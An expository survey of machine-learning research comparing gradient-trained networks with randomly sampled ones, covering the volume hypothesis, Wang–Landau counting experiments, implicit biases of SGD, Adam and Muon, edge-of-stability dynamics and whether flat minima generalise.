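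*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) compares networks found by random sampling ("guess-and-check") with networks trained by SGD, within bands of similar loss. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that classifies every training image correctly can lower its loss without changing any predicted label, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before computing the loss. Within a band, the two methods had very similar test accuracy. The paper concludes that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

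According to the slides, SGD would do much better without the loss bands, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses. The volume hypothesis concerns all the weights that fit the training data, so comparing only networks of equal loss leaves out much of what the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess-and-check with two other gradient-free searches. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random neighbours of the best network so far. Both found networks that generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. The team acknowledges that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis, since the searches do not sample at random. The results do suggest that an optimiser can find networks that generalise well without gradients.

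Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the similarity between SGD and guess-and-check to SGD's starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

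Rescaling a ReLU network's weights leaves its labels unchanged, so the scale doesn't affect guess-and-check, but it strongly affects SGD. If the correct label's output exceeds the other's by a margin m, the loss on that image is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the gradient with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about 0.27 at m = 1 and about two billionths at m = 20. Multiplying every weight in a five-layer network by 5 multiplies the outputs by 5⁵ = 3,125. A network that starts with large weights therefore has almost no gradient left once it classifies the training images correctly, and SGD stops improving it while its decision boundary is still close to some of them.

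Peleg and Hein also objected to how the earlier team adjusted the loss, which was to divide a network's outputs by the size of its weights. This is reasonable for comparing networks of the same shape but can mislead when the shapes differ. Peleg and Hein instead divided the outputs by the maximum rate at which they change as the image changes, which makes the result an approximate measure of distance from the decision boundary. At a given loss, wider networks from guess-and-check seemed to generalise better under the original adjustment but worse under the new one. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

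Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using up to 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Wider networks did better under SGD, but width had little effect on guess-and-check or on the probability that a random network fits the data, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding depth made guess-and-check worse and made SGD either worse or no different, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

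In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fit the training images, but SGD can still change them because the loss keeps falling as the margins grow. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the final networks resembled those that SGD reaches from an ordinary initialisation. At this data size, SGD therefore moves away from a typical fitting network even when it starts from one. Peleg and Hein conclude that functions that generalise well occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

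They trained for 60 passes through the data, whereas Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at the first perfect fit. The extra training probably explains some of SGD's lead, but not all of it. After a single pass, the trained networks had losses comparable to those from guess-and-check, and SGD was still more accurate at equal loss. In one experiment with 10,000 images, Mingard and colleagues trained for 64 more passes after the first perfect fit, and the results still matched the Gaussian process. The two studies differ more in how much data they used.

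### Two theorems about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that width and depth can have opposite effects on guess-and-check. The paper studies matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a neural network. The learner has partial information about an unknown matrix and represents it as a product of other matrices. The entries of these matrices are the weights, their inner size is the width, and the number of matrices is the depth.

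Their first theorem is that guess-and-check generalises worse as width increases. To their knowledge, no one had previously proved that guess-and-check is inferior to gradient descent in a standard model. Their second theorem is that guess-and-check generalises better as depth increases. The theorems cover the model with and without a non-linear activation. The researchers also tested the contrast between width and depth in experiments.

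A two-by-two matrix illustrates the effect of width. With two factors and a width of 1, the matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. If the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row begins with 3, the last entry must be 6. With a large width, each entry is a sum of many random products, and the four entries behave like independent Gaussian draws. Knowing three of them then gives no information about the fourth, as with the lookup table in the previous section.

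Depth has the opposite effect because a long product of random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest. After rescaling, the product is close to rank one. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, random sampling tends to fill in the missing entries correctly.

The theorems do not carry over directly to images. In the lookup table and in very wide matrix products, outputs on different inputs are uncorrelated. Images of the same digit resemble one another, so a network's outputs on them stay correlated however wide its layers are. Depth also made guess-and-check perform worse in Peleg and Hein's experiments, though it helps in the theorem. A bias towards rank one helps when the true solution has rank one, but there is no particular reason to expect it to help with classifying digits from a few examples.

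### High-volume states in larger experiments

Physicists face a similar problem when they count how many arrangements of particles have a given energy. Researchers studying neural networks have borrowed their methods, along with the term entropy, which here means the logarithm of a volume. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that had to separate points on spirals, and found that solutions that generalised well occupied more volume than those that generalised poorly.

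*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several kinds of task and to much more data than guess-and-check can handle. The researchers simulated a network's weights as moving particles and estimated the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the volume in many of their models peaked at a test performance equal to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In those models, a typical network that fits the training data would generalise at least as well as one trained with SGD.

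Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. It was larger in narrow networks, and in one of their examples it disappeared when the network was wide enough. This is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that width improved SGD but did not change the results of random sampling. The dependence on width also makes the high-entropy advantage harder to extend to modern networks, which are very wide.

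### The Wang–Landau experiment

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the experiments favouring SGD had used at most 32 training images, while those favouring volume had used far more. They therefore tested intermediate sizes of 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among ten classes. Guess-and-check would be infeasible even with 30 images, since uniform guesses at ten-way labels would get all 30 right once in 10³⁰ attempts on average.

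They used networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, so that volume becomes a matter of counting. The base network has 75,958 weights and thus about 10^22,866 possible settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, estimates the relative sizes of these numbers by a random walk through the settings. It begins with g equal to 1 everywhere and a factor f equal to e, about 2.718, and repeats four steps:

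1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine in these experiments.
2. Compute the accuracies A′ and Q′ of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate g by f for the pair of accuracies where the walk now stands, and add one to that pair's count of visits.

The third step steers the walk away from pairs whose estimated volume is already high. If the current estimates are e¹⁰ for one pair and e⁴ for another, the walk accepts every proposed move from the first to the second, but only about one in 400 in the other direction. The walk still returns often to a pair with a large true volume, because many random flips lead there, and each visit raises that pair's estimate. The walk visits all pairs equally often only when the estimates are proportional to the true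 volumes.

When the algorithm has visited all pairs roughly equally often, it clears the counts and replaces f by its square root, so later corrections are smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped once ln f had fallen from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷, which takes 17 square roots. To save time, they covered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a ten-point range around the peak. They divided that range among several walks that occasionally exchanged networks. The longest computation still took 645 hours, with about 970 million steps per walk.

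The result for each case is a curve showing how many perfectly fitting networks have each test accuracy. The curves fall so steeply on both sides of the peak that guess-and-check would almost certainly return a network with test accuracy close to the peak. The team compared this peak accuracy with that of networks trained by gradient descent, using either the whole training set at each step (GD) or small batches (SGD). Since a weight of 1 or −1 cannot change by a small amount, they trained with BinaryConnect, which applies the updates to a decimal copy of each weight and uses only the copy's sign in the network.

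For the base network on MNIST, random sampling reached 28.5%, 66.6% and 75.0% test accuracy at the three sizes, and gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%. The table shows gradient descent's lead over random sampling in percentage points for every case. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images in the same format. The deeper network has one more layer, and the wider one has twice as many neurons in its hidden layer.

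| Dataset and network | GD, 30 images | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
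| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Gradient descent's lead over random sampling is smaller at 300 images than at 30 in all twelve comparisons. From 300 to 600 images, it shrinks in eight comparisons and grows in four. Those four are both comparisons for the deeper network on MNIST and the SGD comparisons for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. The increases are no larger than the variation between training runs, so they may be noise. At 600 images, gradient descent is still ahead in all twelve comparisons, by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

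Measuring gradient descent's lead over random sampling in percentage points exaggerates how much the lead shrinks on MNIST as data grow, because two methods that both approach 100% accuracy have less room to differ. The ratio of their test errors rises instead. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent at 30 training images, 2.0 times as many at 300 and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.6 and then 1.4. The claim that gradient descent loses its advantage as data grow therefore has clearer support from Fashion-MNIST than from MNIST.

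Pakman and colleagues suggest that the trend reflects how much the fitting networks vary. With 30 images, a great many networks fit, and their test accuracies differ widely. SGD finds unusual ones that generalise much better than the rest. More images narrow the range of accuracies, and the curves did become sharper as the training set grew. The typical fitting network then comes closer to the one SGD finds.

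If the trend continued, the lead would eventually vanish, which would agree with the results of Yang and colleagues and with those of Mingard and colleagues at 10,000 images. However, these studies differ in much more than data size. One treats the network as infinitely wide, another simulates continuous weights, and the third allows only two values per weight. No one has tested a single ordinary network on training sets ranging from 30 to 10,000 images. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate a geometric effect in small networks, not to model large-scale training.

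The effect of network width is also unsettled. In five of the six cases in the Wang–Landau experiment, random sampling did better with the wider network than with the base network, but Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect. Pakman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the particular networks and datasets used.

### Differences that test accuracy can miss

These comparisons mostly measure accuracy on small image tasks, with test images of the same kind as the training images. Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a network generalises depends on the test inputs as well as on the network and its training set. They therefore regard volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, not as an explanation in its own right. An ordinary test set is also unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a network goes wrong on one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 images has about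 a 1% chance of including such an input.

Sampled and trained networks can differ even when their test accuracy is similar. In experiments on modular arithmetic, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares high-volume networks from a sampling method with networks trained using AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. Both kinds generalised well at first. After both had memorised some new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank, meaning they spread information over more independent directions.

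These tests could miss a difference in planning depth or goal horizon in the same way. The image classifiers tested give one answer per input, so they have no future steps to plan or later outcomes to aim for. None of the experiments used a large language model, for which guess-and-check is far from feasible.

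## How the update rule chooses among equal fits

A model with two weights is enough to show why gradient descent and guess-and-check can return different solutions. It also shows that some apparent effects of the optimiser have other causes.

### One equation and three answers

Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and correct output 5. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ fits it whenever

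w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The solutions form a line. They all give the same output on the training input, but on the input (1, 0) the model outputs w₁, which can be any number.

For the loss L = ½r², where r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 is the error, the gradient is (r, 2r), which always lies along the direction (1, 2). Starting from zero, gradient descent can therefore only reach points of the form (t, 2t). Such a point fits when t + 4t = 5, so training ends at (1, 2). This is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), because the direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line of solutions. From a start at (3, 0), gradient descent would end at (3.4, 0.8), the solution closest to (3, 0).

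We can also write each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and train u₁ and u₂ instead. The gradients become 2u₁r and 4u₂r. With very small steps, each u grows in proportion to its size, and u₂ grows at twice the proportional rate of u₁. If both w's start at the same tiny value α, w₂ has grown by a factor of G² by the time w₁ has grown by a factor of G. The model fits when αG + 2αG² = 5. For α equal to one millionth, G is about 1,580 and training ends near (0.002, 2.499). As α shrinks, the endpoint tends to (0, 2.5), a sparse solution that gives the first input no weight.

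Sign descent ignores the size of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. It is a simplified version of Adam, the most common optimiser for language models. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so a steady gradient produces steps of about the same length whether it is large or small. In the example, both weights rise from zero with the same value t until 3t = 5, which gives the solution (5/3, 5/3). The steps have to shrink, or the weights will keep jumping back and forth across the line. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove that, for one training example, sign descent from zero converges to a solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, provided the step sizes tend to zero but their sum is infinite.

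| Training method | Solution | Euclidean norm | Largest weight | Sum of weights | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient descent on squares, tiny start | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sign descent from zero | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

Each method finds the solution that is smallest by a different measure. A uniform draw is equally likely to land anywhere on a finite stretch of the line, such as the part between (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) where neither weight is negative. Drawing from that stretch gives an output on (1, 0) anywhere between 0 and 5, and the draw lands within 0.1 of (1, 2) only 3.6% of the time.

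If guess-and-check draws w₁ and w₂ from a standard bell curve and keeps only pairs with a tiny error, those pairs centre on (1, 2) and spread along the line of exact fits with a standard deviation of 1. Gradient descent with starting points drawn from the same bell curve produces exactly the same distribution, because it moves each point perpendicular to the line and leaves its position along the line unchanged. In this case, the optimiser adds no bias relative to guess-and-check.

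The sparse solution comes from squaring the weights and starting small, not from the optimiser alone. If guess-and-check draws u₁ and u₂ from a narrow bell curve, the pairs that fit also concentrate near (0, 2.5). Only sign descent differs from guess-and-check here, since when it starts from the standard bell curve, its endpoints centre on (5/3, 5/3).

*How To Think About Overparameterized Models* extends the geometric picture to large networks. If k weights have to satisfy n equations, with k much larger than n, the exact solutions typically form a surface with at least k − n dimensions. The essay argues that gradient descent goes to roughly the point on this surface nearest its start, because the gradient near the surface is perpendicular to it and the weights of large networks tend to change little in training. A commenter objects that each step depends only on the current weights, not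 on where training started, and that the path can be very crooked. In the squared-weights example, gradient descent from u = (1, 1) ends at about (1.162, 1.351), which is close to the nearest solution, (1.151, 1.356), but not equal to it.

For linear regression with more weights than examples, the nearest-point rule has been proved for both full gradient descent and SGD, given suitable step sizes. In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) extend it to linear models that learn a bell curve over the weights instead of a single setting. Among the distributions that fit the data, training then finds the one closest to the initial distribution. They stress that this result depends on how the model encodes the curve's spread and does not hold in the same form for another standard encoding.

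### The scale of the starting weights

A small change to the squared weights shows what the starting scale does. Let each weight be a difference of squares, w = u² − v², and start every u and v at the same value a. The model's weights then begin at exactly zero for any a. With very small steps, they follow

w₁ = 2a² sinh(θ), w₂ = 2a² sinh(2θ)

where θ rises from zero until the model fits. The function sinh is nearly a straight line for small θ and nearly exponential for large θ.

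| Start a | Solution | Growth of u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.5% |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 56% |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 158-fold |

When the initial weights are large, tiny relative changes are enough to fit the data, so the model behaves like an ordinary linear one and finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In a deep network, it amounts to learning new weights for features that were already present in the random network. When the initial weights are small, they have to change a great deal, and the solution relies mostly on the input with the larger effect. In a deep network, this is the feature-learning regime, in which the hidden layers change what they compute.

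Width also has an effect, which depends on how the weights are scaled. Wenger and colleagues explain that one scaling makes an infinitely wide network behave like a linear model on fixed features, while another, the maximal update parametrisation, preserves feature learning at any width. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, SGD did better with smaller starting weights, and the starting scale may be part of the reason.

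### From smallest norm to largest margin

Classification usually has no exact fit at which training can stop. The logistic loss from the previous section, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), keeps falling as an example's output m moves further onto the correct side. Once a model classifies every example correctly, its weights therefore grow without limit while their direction converges.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest Euclidean margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. This holds from any starting point if some linear classifier gets every training example right, the loss is logistic or exponential, and the step size is constant and small enough.

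A correctly classified example's pull on the weights falls off roughly as e⁻ᵐ, where m is the size of the model's output for that example. If two examples have m = 10 and m = 12, the one closer to the boundary pulls about 7 times as hard. When the weights have doubled, m is 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and gradient descent keeps turning the boundary away from them. This takes very long because the weights grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling the norm reached after a million steps takes about a trillion steps, so an ordinary training run may stop far from the limit.

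A weaker version of the theorem holds for homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without offsets are an example. Lyu and Li proved in 2019 that gradient descent on homogeneous networks can converge only to directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, according to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026). A direction can satisfy these conditions without having the largest margin overall. Most large networks have residual connections, which generally break homogeneity.

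Gronich and Vardi prove similar results for other optimisers. Adam tends towards a large margin relative to the largest single weight, as sign descent does in the example. Their theorem requires a decaying learning rate and a network that is both homogeneous and smooth, which rules out ordinary ReLU. They also assume that the weights converge in direction and that the limiting direction has a positive margin. To test the theory, they trained networks with one hidden layer to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 images, until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent, Adam-like methods and the newer optimiser Muon each achieved the largest margin by the measure the theory assigns to it, even with ordinary ReLU.

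Muon, which developers have used to train large language models such as Kimi K2, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon keeps the gradient matrix's directions but sets all its singular values to about 1, so the update is about equally large along each direction, just as sign descent's update is equally large for each weight. A single row of weights has only one singular value, so in the two-weight example Muon changes only the gradient's length and ends at (1, 2), like gradient descent.

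*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which gradient descent and idealised Muon reach different solutions. The model has a 2 × 2 weight matrix W, and the only training example is a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal. The output is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂. Gradient descent makes W₁₁ twice as large as W₂₂, while idealised Muon makes them equal.

Their main theorem, however, is that Muon as engineers run it ends up in the same direction as gradient descent on linearly separable data. The software divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant, typically 10⁻⁷, to avoid dividing by zero, and then approximately equalises the singular values in five rounds. Late in training the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so the division only rescales it. The fixed number of rounds then also acts as a rescaling, and every step is almost an ordinary gradient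 step. A run that ends while its gradients are still far above 10⁻⁷ never reaches this stage, and its solution may look more like that of idealised Muon. A similar constant in Adam led earlier researchers to conflicting theorems about Adam's limit.

### Why large steps rule out sharp solutions

These limits mostly assume small steps. Large steps add a different kind of selection. Suppose the loss near a solution is ½ax², where x is the distance from the solution and a is the curvature. A step of size η changes x to

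x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

If the curvature a is greater than 2/η, where η is the step size, then 1 − ηa is below −1, and each step lands on the opposite side of the minimum, further away than before. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bowl with curvatures 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the threshold 2/η is 22.2, which is above both curvatures, so gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11, the threshold is 18.2, and the distance from the minimum along the steep direction grows by 20% per step.

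Sharpness is the curvature in the steepest direction. In the original two-weight example it is 5 at every solution, so it does not distinguish between them. With squared weights it is 4w₁ + 16w₂, which is 40 at the sparse solution (0, 2.5), 36 at (1, 2) and 20 at (5, 0). With a step size η of 1/16, the stability threshold is 32, so only solutions with w₂ below 1.5 are stable. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at the sparse solution with this step size, although it reaches that solution with small steps. Among the solutions without negative weights, (5, 0) is the flattest but has the largest norm.

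Real networks reach the threshold because their sharpness tends to rise during training. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image network with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. With ordinary steps, training goes through a repeating sequence:

1. Sharpness rises until it passes 2/η.
2. The weights begin to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time.
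3. The swings become large enough to raise the loss briefly.
4. Sharpness stops rising and the swings shrink again, without the network losing what it has learned.

If the weights swing a distance δ to either side along a direction with curvature S, the average loss is higher by about ½Sδ², so gradient descent, averaged over the swings, also moves the weights to where S is lower. Sharpness then hovers at or just above 2/η while the loss continues to fall over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this the edge of stability. In one test, they trained a network with a threshold 2/η of 200 until it reached the edge, then reduced the step size so that the threshold became 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold.

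The theory of this regime is still incomplete. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves for one simple function that training ends with sharpness just below 2/η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen and Damian, 2024) derives equations for the training path averaged over its oscillations. These equations accurately predict the long-term course of training in ordinary networks, and they indicate that adaptive optimisers such as Adam drift towards regions that allow larger steps. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) reports that, in a network trained on clothing images, the sharpest directions rotated away during unstable periods and rotated back during stable training.

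Small-batch SGD can move away from a solution that is flat enough on average for full gradient descent if the loss curves sharply on some examples. Suppose two training examples have the same best value for some weight, but their losses have curvatures of 1 and 19, which average 10. At a learning rate of η = 0.12, full gradient descent multiplies the distance from that value by −0.2 at each step and converges quickly. SGD that alternates between the examples multiplies it by 0.88 and then by −1.28, so the distance grows by about 13% every two steps.

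When no single set of weights is best for every example, random batches also keep the weights jittering. The jitter raises the average loss most where curvature is high, which adds to the drift towards flatter regions. The variance of the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, so it is 16 times as large with a batch of 32 as with a batch of 512. If the network fits every example exactly and the loss is the squared error, every example's gradient is zero and the jitter stops. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which large steps and small batches kept sharpness lower throughout training. Under SGD, however, sharpness does not settle at a fixed value.

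### Whether flat solutions are better

The usual argument for flat solutions is that they need less precision to describe, and simpler descriptions tend to generalise. A 2026 paper by Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts (summarised in the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*) links unstable training to flatter solutions, and flatter solutions to better performance on new data. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

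One difficulty is that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. Suppose a model multiplies its input by ab, and the correct multiplier is 1. The settings (a = 1, b = 1) and (a = 10, b = 0.1) both fit perfectly and compute the same function, but for an input of 1 their sharpness is 2 and about 100, respectively.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of a dataset and measured how far they could move the weights in random directions before the loss on the smallest fraction rose above a threshold. Networks trained on 60 handwritten digits reached 67.5% test accuracy, and networks trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both groups fit the 60 digits, but the more accurate networks sat in much narrower regions of low loss, as measured on those 60 digits.

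Adding data changes which solutions are flattest. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, the regions around nearly all solutions shrank as the training set grew, but those around poor solutions shrank faster, until solutions that had been relatively sharp were the flattest left. Extra examples with wrong labels also led to narrow regions, and the networks trained on them generalised badly. Most sharp solutions are probably bad, so looking for sharp ones would not help.

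For a fixed training set, the usual link between flatness and test accuracy did appear. Smaller batches and an optimiser designed to seek flat regions both led to wider regions and modestly better test accuracy. The link failed again in modular arithmetic, where extending training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the training loss but sharply raised test accuracy and made the region around the solution much narrower. The final network uses a simple rule that needs precise weights. Random directions give a poor measure of a region's size, though Fan and colleagues argue that the differences they found on images are much larger than the error. Flatness therefore helps predict which solution a given optimiser will reach on given data, but it is a poor general measure of how well a solution generalises.

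### What changes when the optimiser changes

Engineers mostly choose optimisers for speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that this overlooks how the optimiser affects what a network learns. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser helps determine which of those training can reach.

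In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, using SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) or Shampoo, which accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They started all three optimisers from the same weights and tuned each one separately. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their hidden layers spread information over fewer independent directions.

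Pascanu and colleagues concede that rewriting the model might achieve whatever a new optimiser can. With the squared weights, for example, training u by gradient descent is the same, for very small steps, as training w with each weight's step multiplied by 4w. But they argue that one approach may be much easier than the other, especially when engineers start from a finished model whose architecture they cannot change.

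Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) provide more direct evidence in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They built a linear network with seven input channels and seven output channels that share one hidden layer. Each input channel encodes the same four numbers in its own way, and the correct output for a number is the same whichever channels are used. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output channels, and both SGD and a simplified Muon fit these perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct answers on the other 35 pairings, but the Muon network did not. The Muon network's hidden layer used many more directions than the four the task requires, which suggests that it had memorised the pairings separately. The researchers attribute the difference to SGD learning the strongest patterns first, while Muon learns all of them at once.

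A two-layer transformer showed the same contrast when it learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2, but it did poorly on −2 when trained with the full Muon optimiser.

Which optimiser generalises better depends on whether the strongest pattern in the data also holds in new cases. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each image of a digit, in a position that revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on it less than Muon did and did better on images without it, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

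In apparent conflict with these results, Mingard and colleagues found that several optimisers reached much the same functions with similar probabilities. But they tested ordinary images of the same kind as the training data, where most good solutions agree, while Dragutinović and colleagues tested inputs for which the training data do not determine the output, such as (1, 0) in the two-weight example. Optimisers can also select different functions that perform equally well on ordinary test data. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports this for forecasts of financial time series, where the data contain little signal and the functions had statistically indistinguishable test losses.

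The choice of optimiser measurably affects a language model's weights. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, with AdamW and with Muon, and measured the stable rank of each weight matrix (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value). The stable rank averaged 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon, so Muon had spread the weights over more directions. The AdamW model's internal signals were sparser, with fewer of them large at any one time.

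The traces affect later training. When Liu and colleagues trained the two models further on mathematics, coding or following instructions, each forgot least, for a given amount of new learning, if they kept using its original optimiser. Qu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two models with 561 million weights, which they trained further on encyclopedia text. They report perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, as a fraction of its value before the extra training:

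| First optimiser | Further training with Muon | Further training with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Adam | 0.719 | 0.710 |

The differences are small, but they go in opposite directions for the two models, so neither optimiser is better overall at further training. However, the model trained with Muon scored slightly higher on a general benchmark before the extra training, and the GPT-2 trained with Muon also did slightly better on held-out text. These experiments therefore separate the choice among equal fits from a difference in fit less cleanly than the channel experiment does. They also don't include a large model trained from scratch with SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train one, because plain SGD becomes unstable at that scale.

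## Learning in stages, and solutions that small steps miss

In the previous section, SGD generalised to unseen pairings of channels and Muon did not, apparently because SGD had learned the strongest patterns first. The order of learning can therefore affect which solution a network ends up with. In gradient descent, that order depends on which changes lower the loss at each step, and some solutions don't lower it at all until they are nearly complete.

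### One step ahead

Gradient descent is the answer to a planning problem that has only one step. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, look for the change Δ to the weights w that minimises

|Δ|²/(2η) + L(w) + ∇L(w)·Δ

The first term penalizes large changes, and the other two are a straight-line estimate of the loss after the step. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero, so Δ/η + ∇L(w) = 0 and Δ = −η∇L(w). This is the gradient descent update, and it does not depend on what the step makes possible later.

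Vastola and colleagues then plan a whole path instead of a single step. They look for the path that minimizes the sum of the penalty and the loss over all future time, with later moments discounted by a factor e^(−γt). With a high discount rate γ, the best path is again gradient descent, and with a lower one it has momentum. In an example with two valleys in the loss, the best path climbs out of the shallower valley and ends in the deeper one, while gradient descent stays in the shallower one. However, the researchers computed that path using full knowledge of the loss. In a real network, the loss and its slope are known only near the current weights, and the momentum engineers use is an average of past gradients rather than a forecast.

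The loss function also affects how short-sighted training is. *Planning to Learn* (2026) compares the weight that different losses give to an example on which the model currently succeeds with probability p. Maximising the success rate directly, as in reinforcement learning, gives a weight of p(1 − p). Cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting labels or text, gives 1 − p. If the model succeeds 1% of the time on one example and 50% on another, direct maximisation gives them weights of about 0.01 and 0.25, while cross-entropy gives them 0.99 and 0.5. Direct maximisation thus concentrates on examples where the model already succeeds about half the time. The paper proposes replacing the factor p in p(1 − p) with the success probability that the model could reach in the remaining training. This rule is close to cross-entropy early in a long run and approaches direct maximisation near the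 end.

### Strong features first

The simplest network that learns in stages is linear and has one hidden layer. Suppose that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance, and that the correct output depends on several independent features of the input. A feature's strength σ measures how strongly it links input and output. The network represents the feature through two weights in series, a into the hidden layer and b out of it, so its current estimate of the strength is s = ab. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, show that with very small steps the weights follow

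da/dt = b(σ − ab), db/dt = a(σ − ab)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

ds/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s) = 2s(σ − s)

From a small starting value s₀, growth is nearly exponential at first and levels off as s approaches σ. Solving the equation, s reaches half of σ at about

t = ln(σ/s₀) / (2σ)

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With s₀ = 0.0001, a feature of strength 3 is half learned at t = 1.7, and a feature of strength 1 at t = 4.6.

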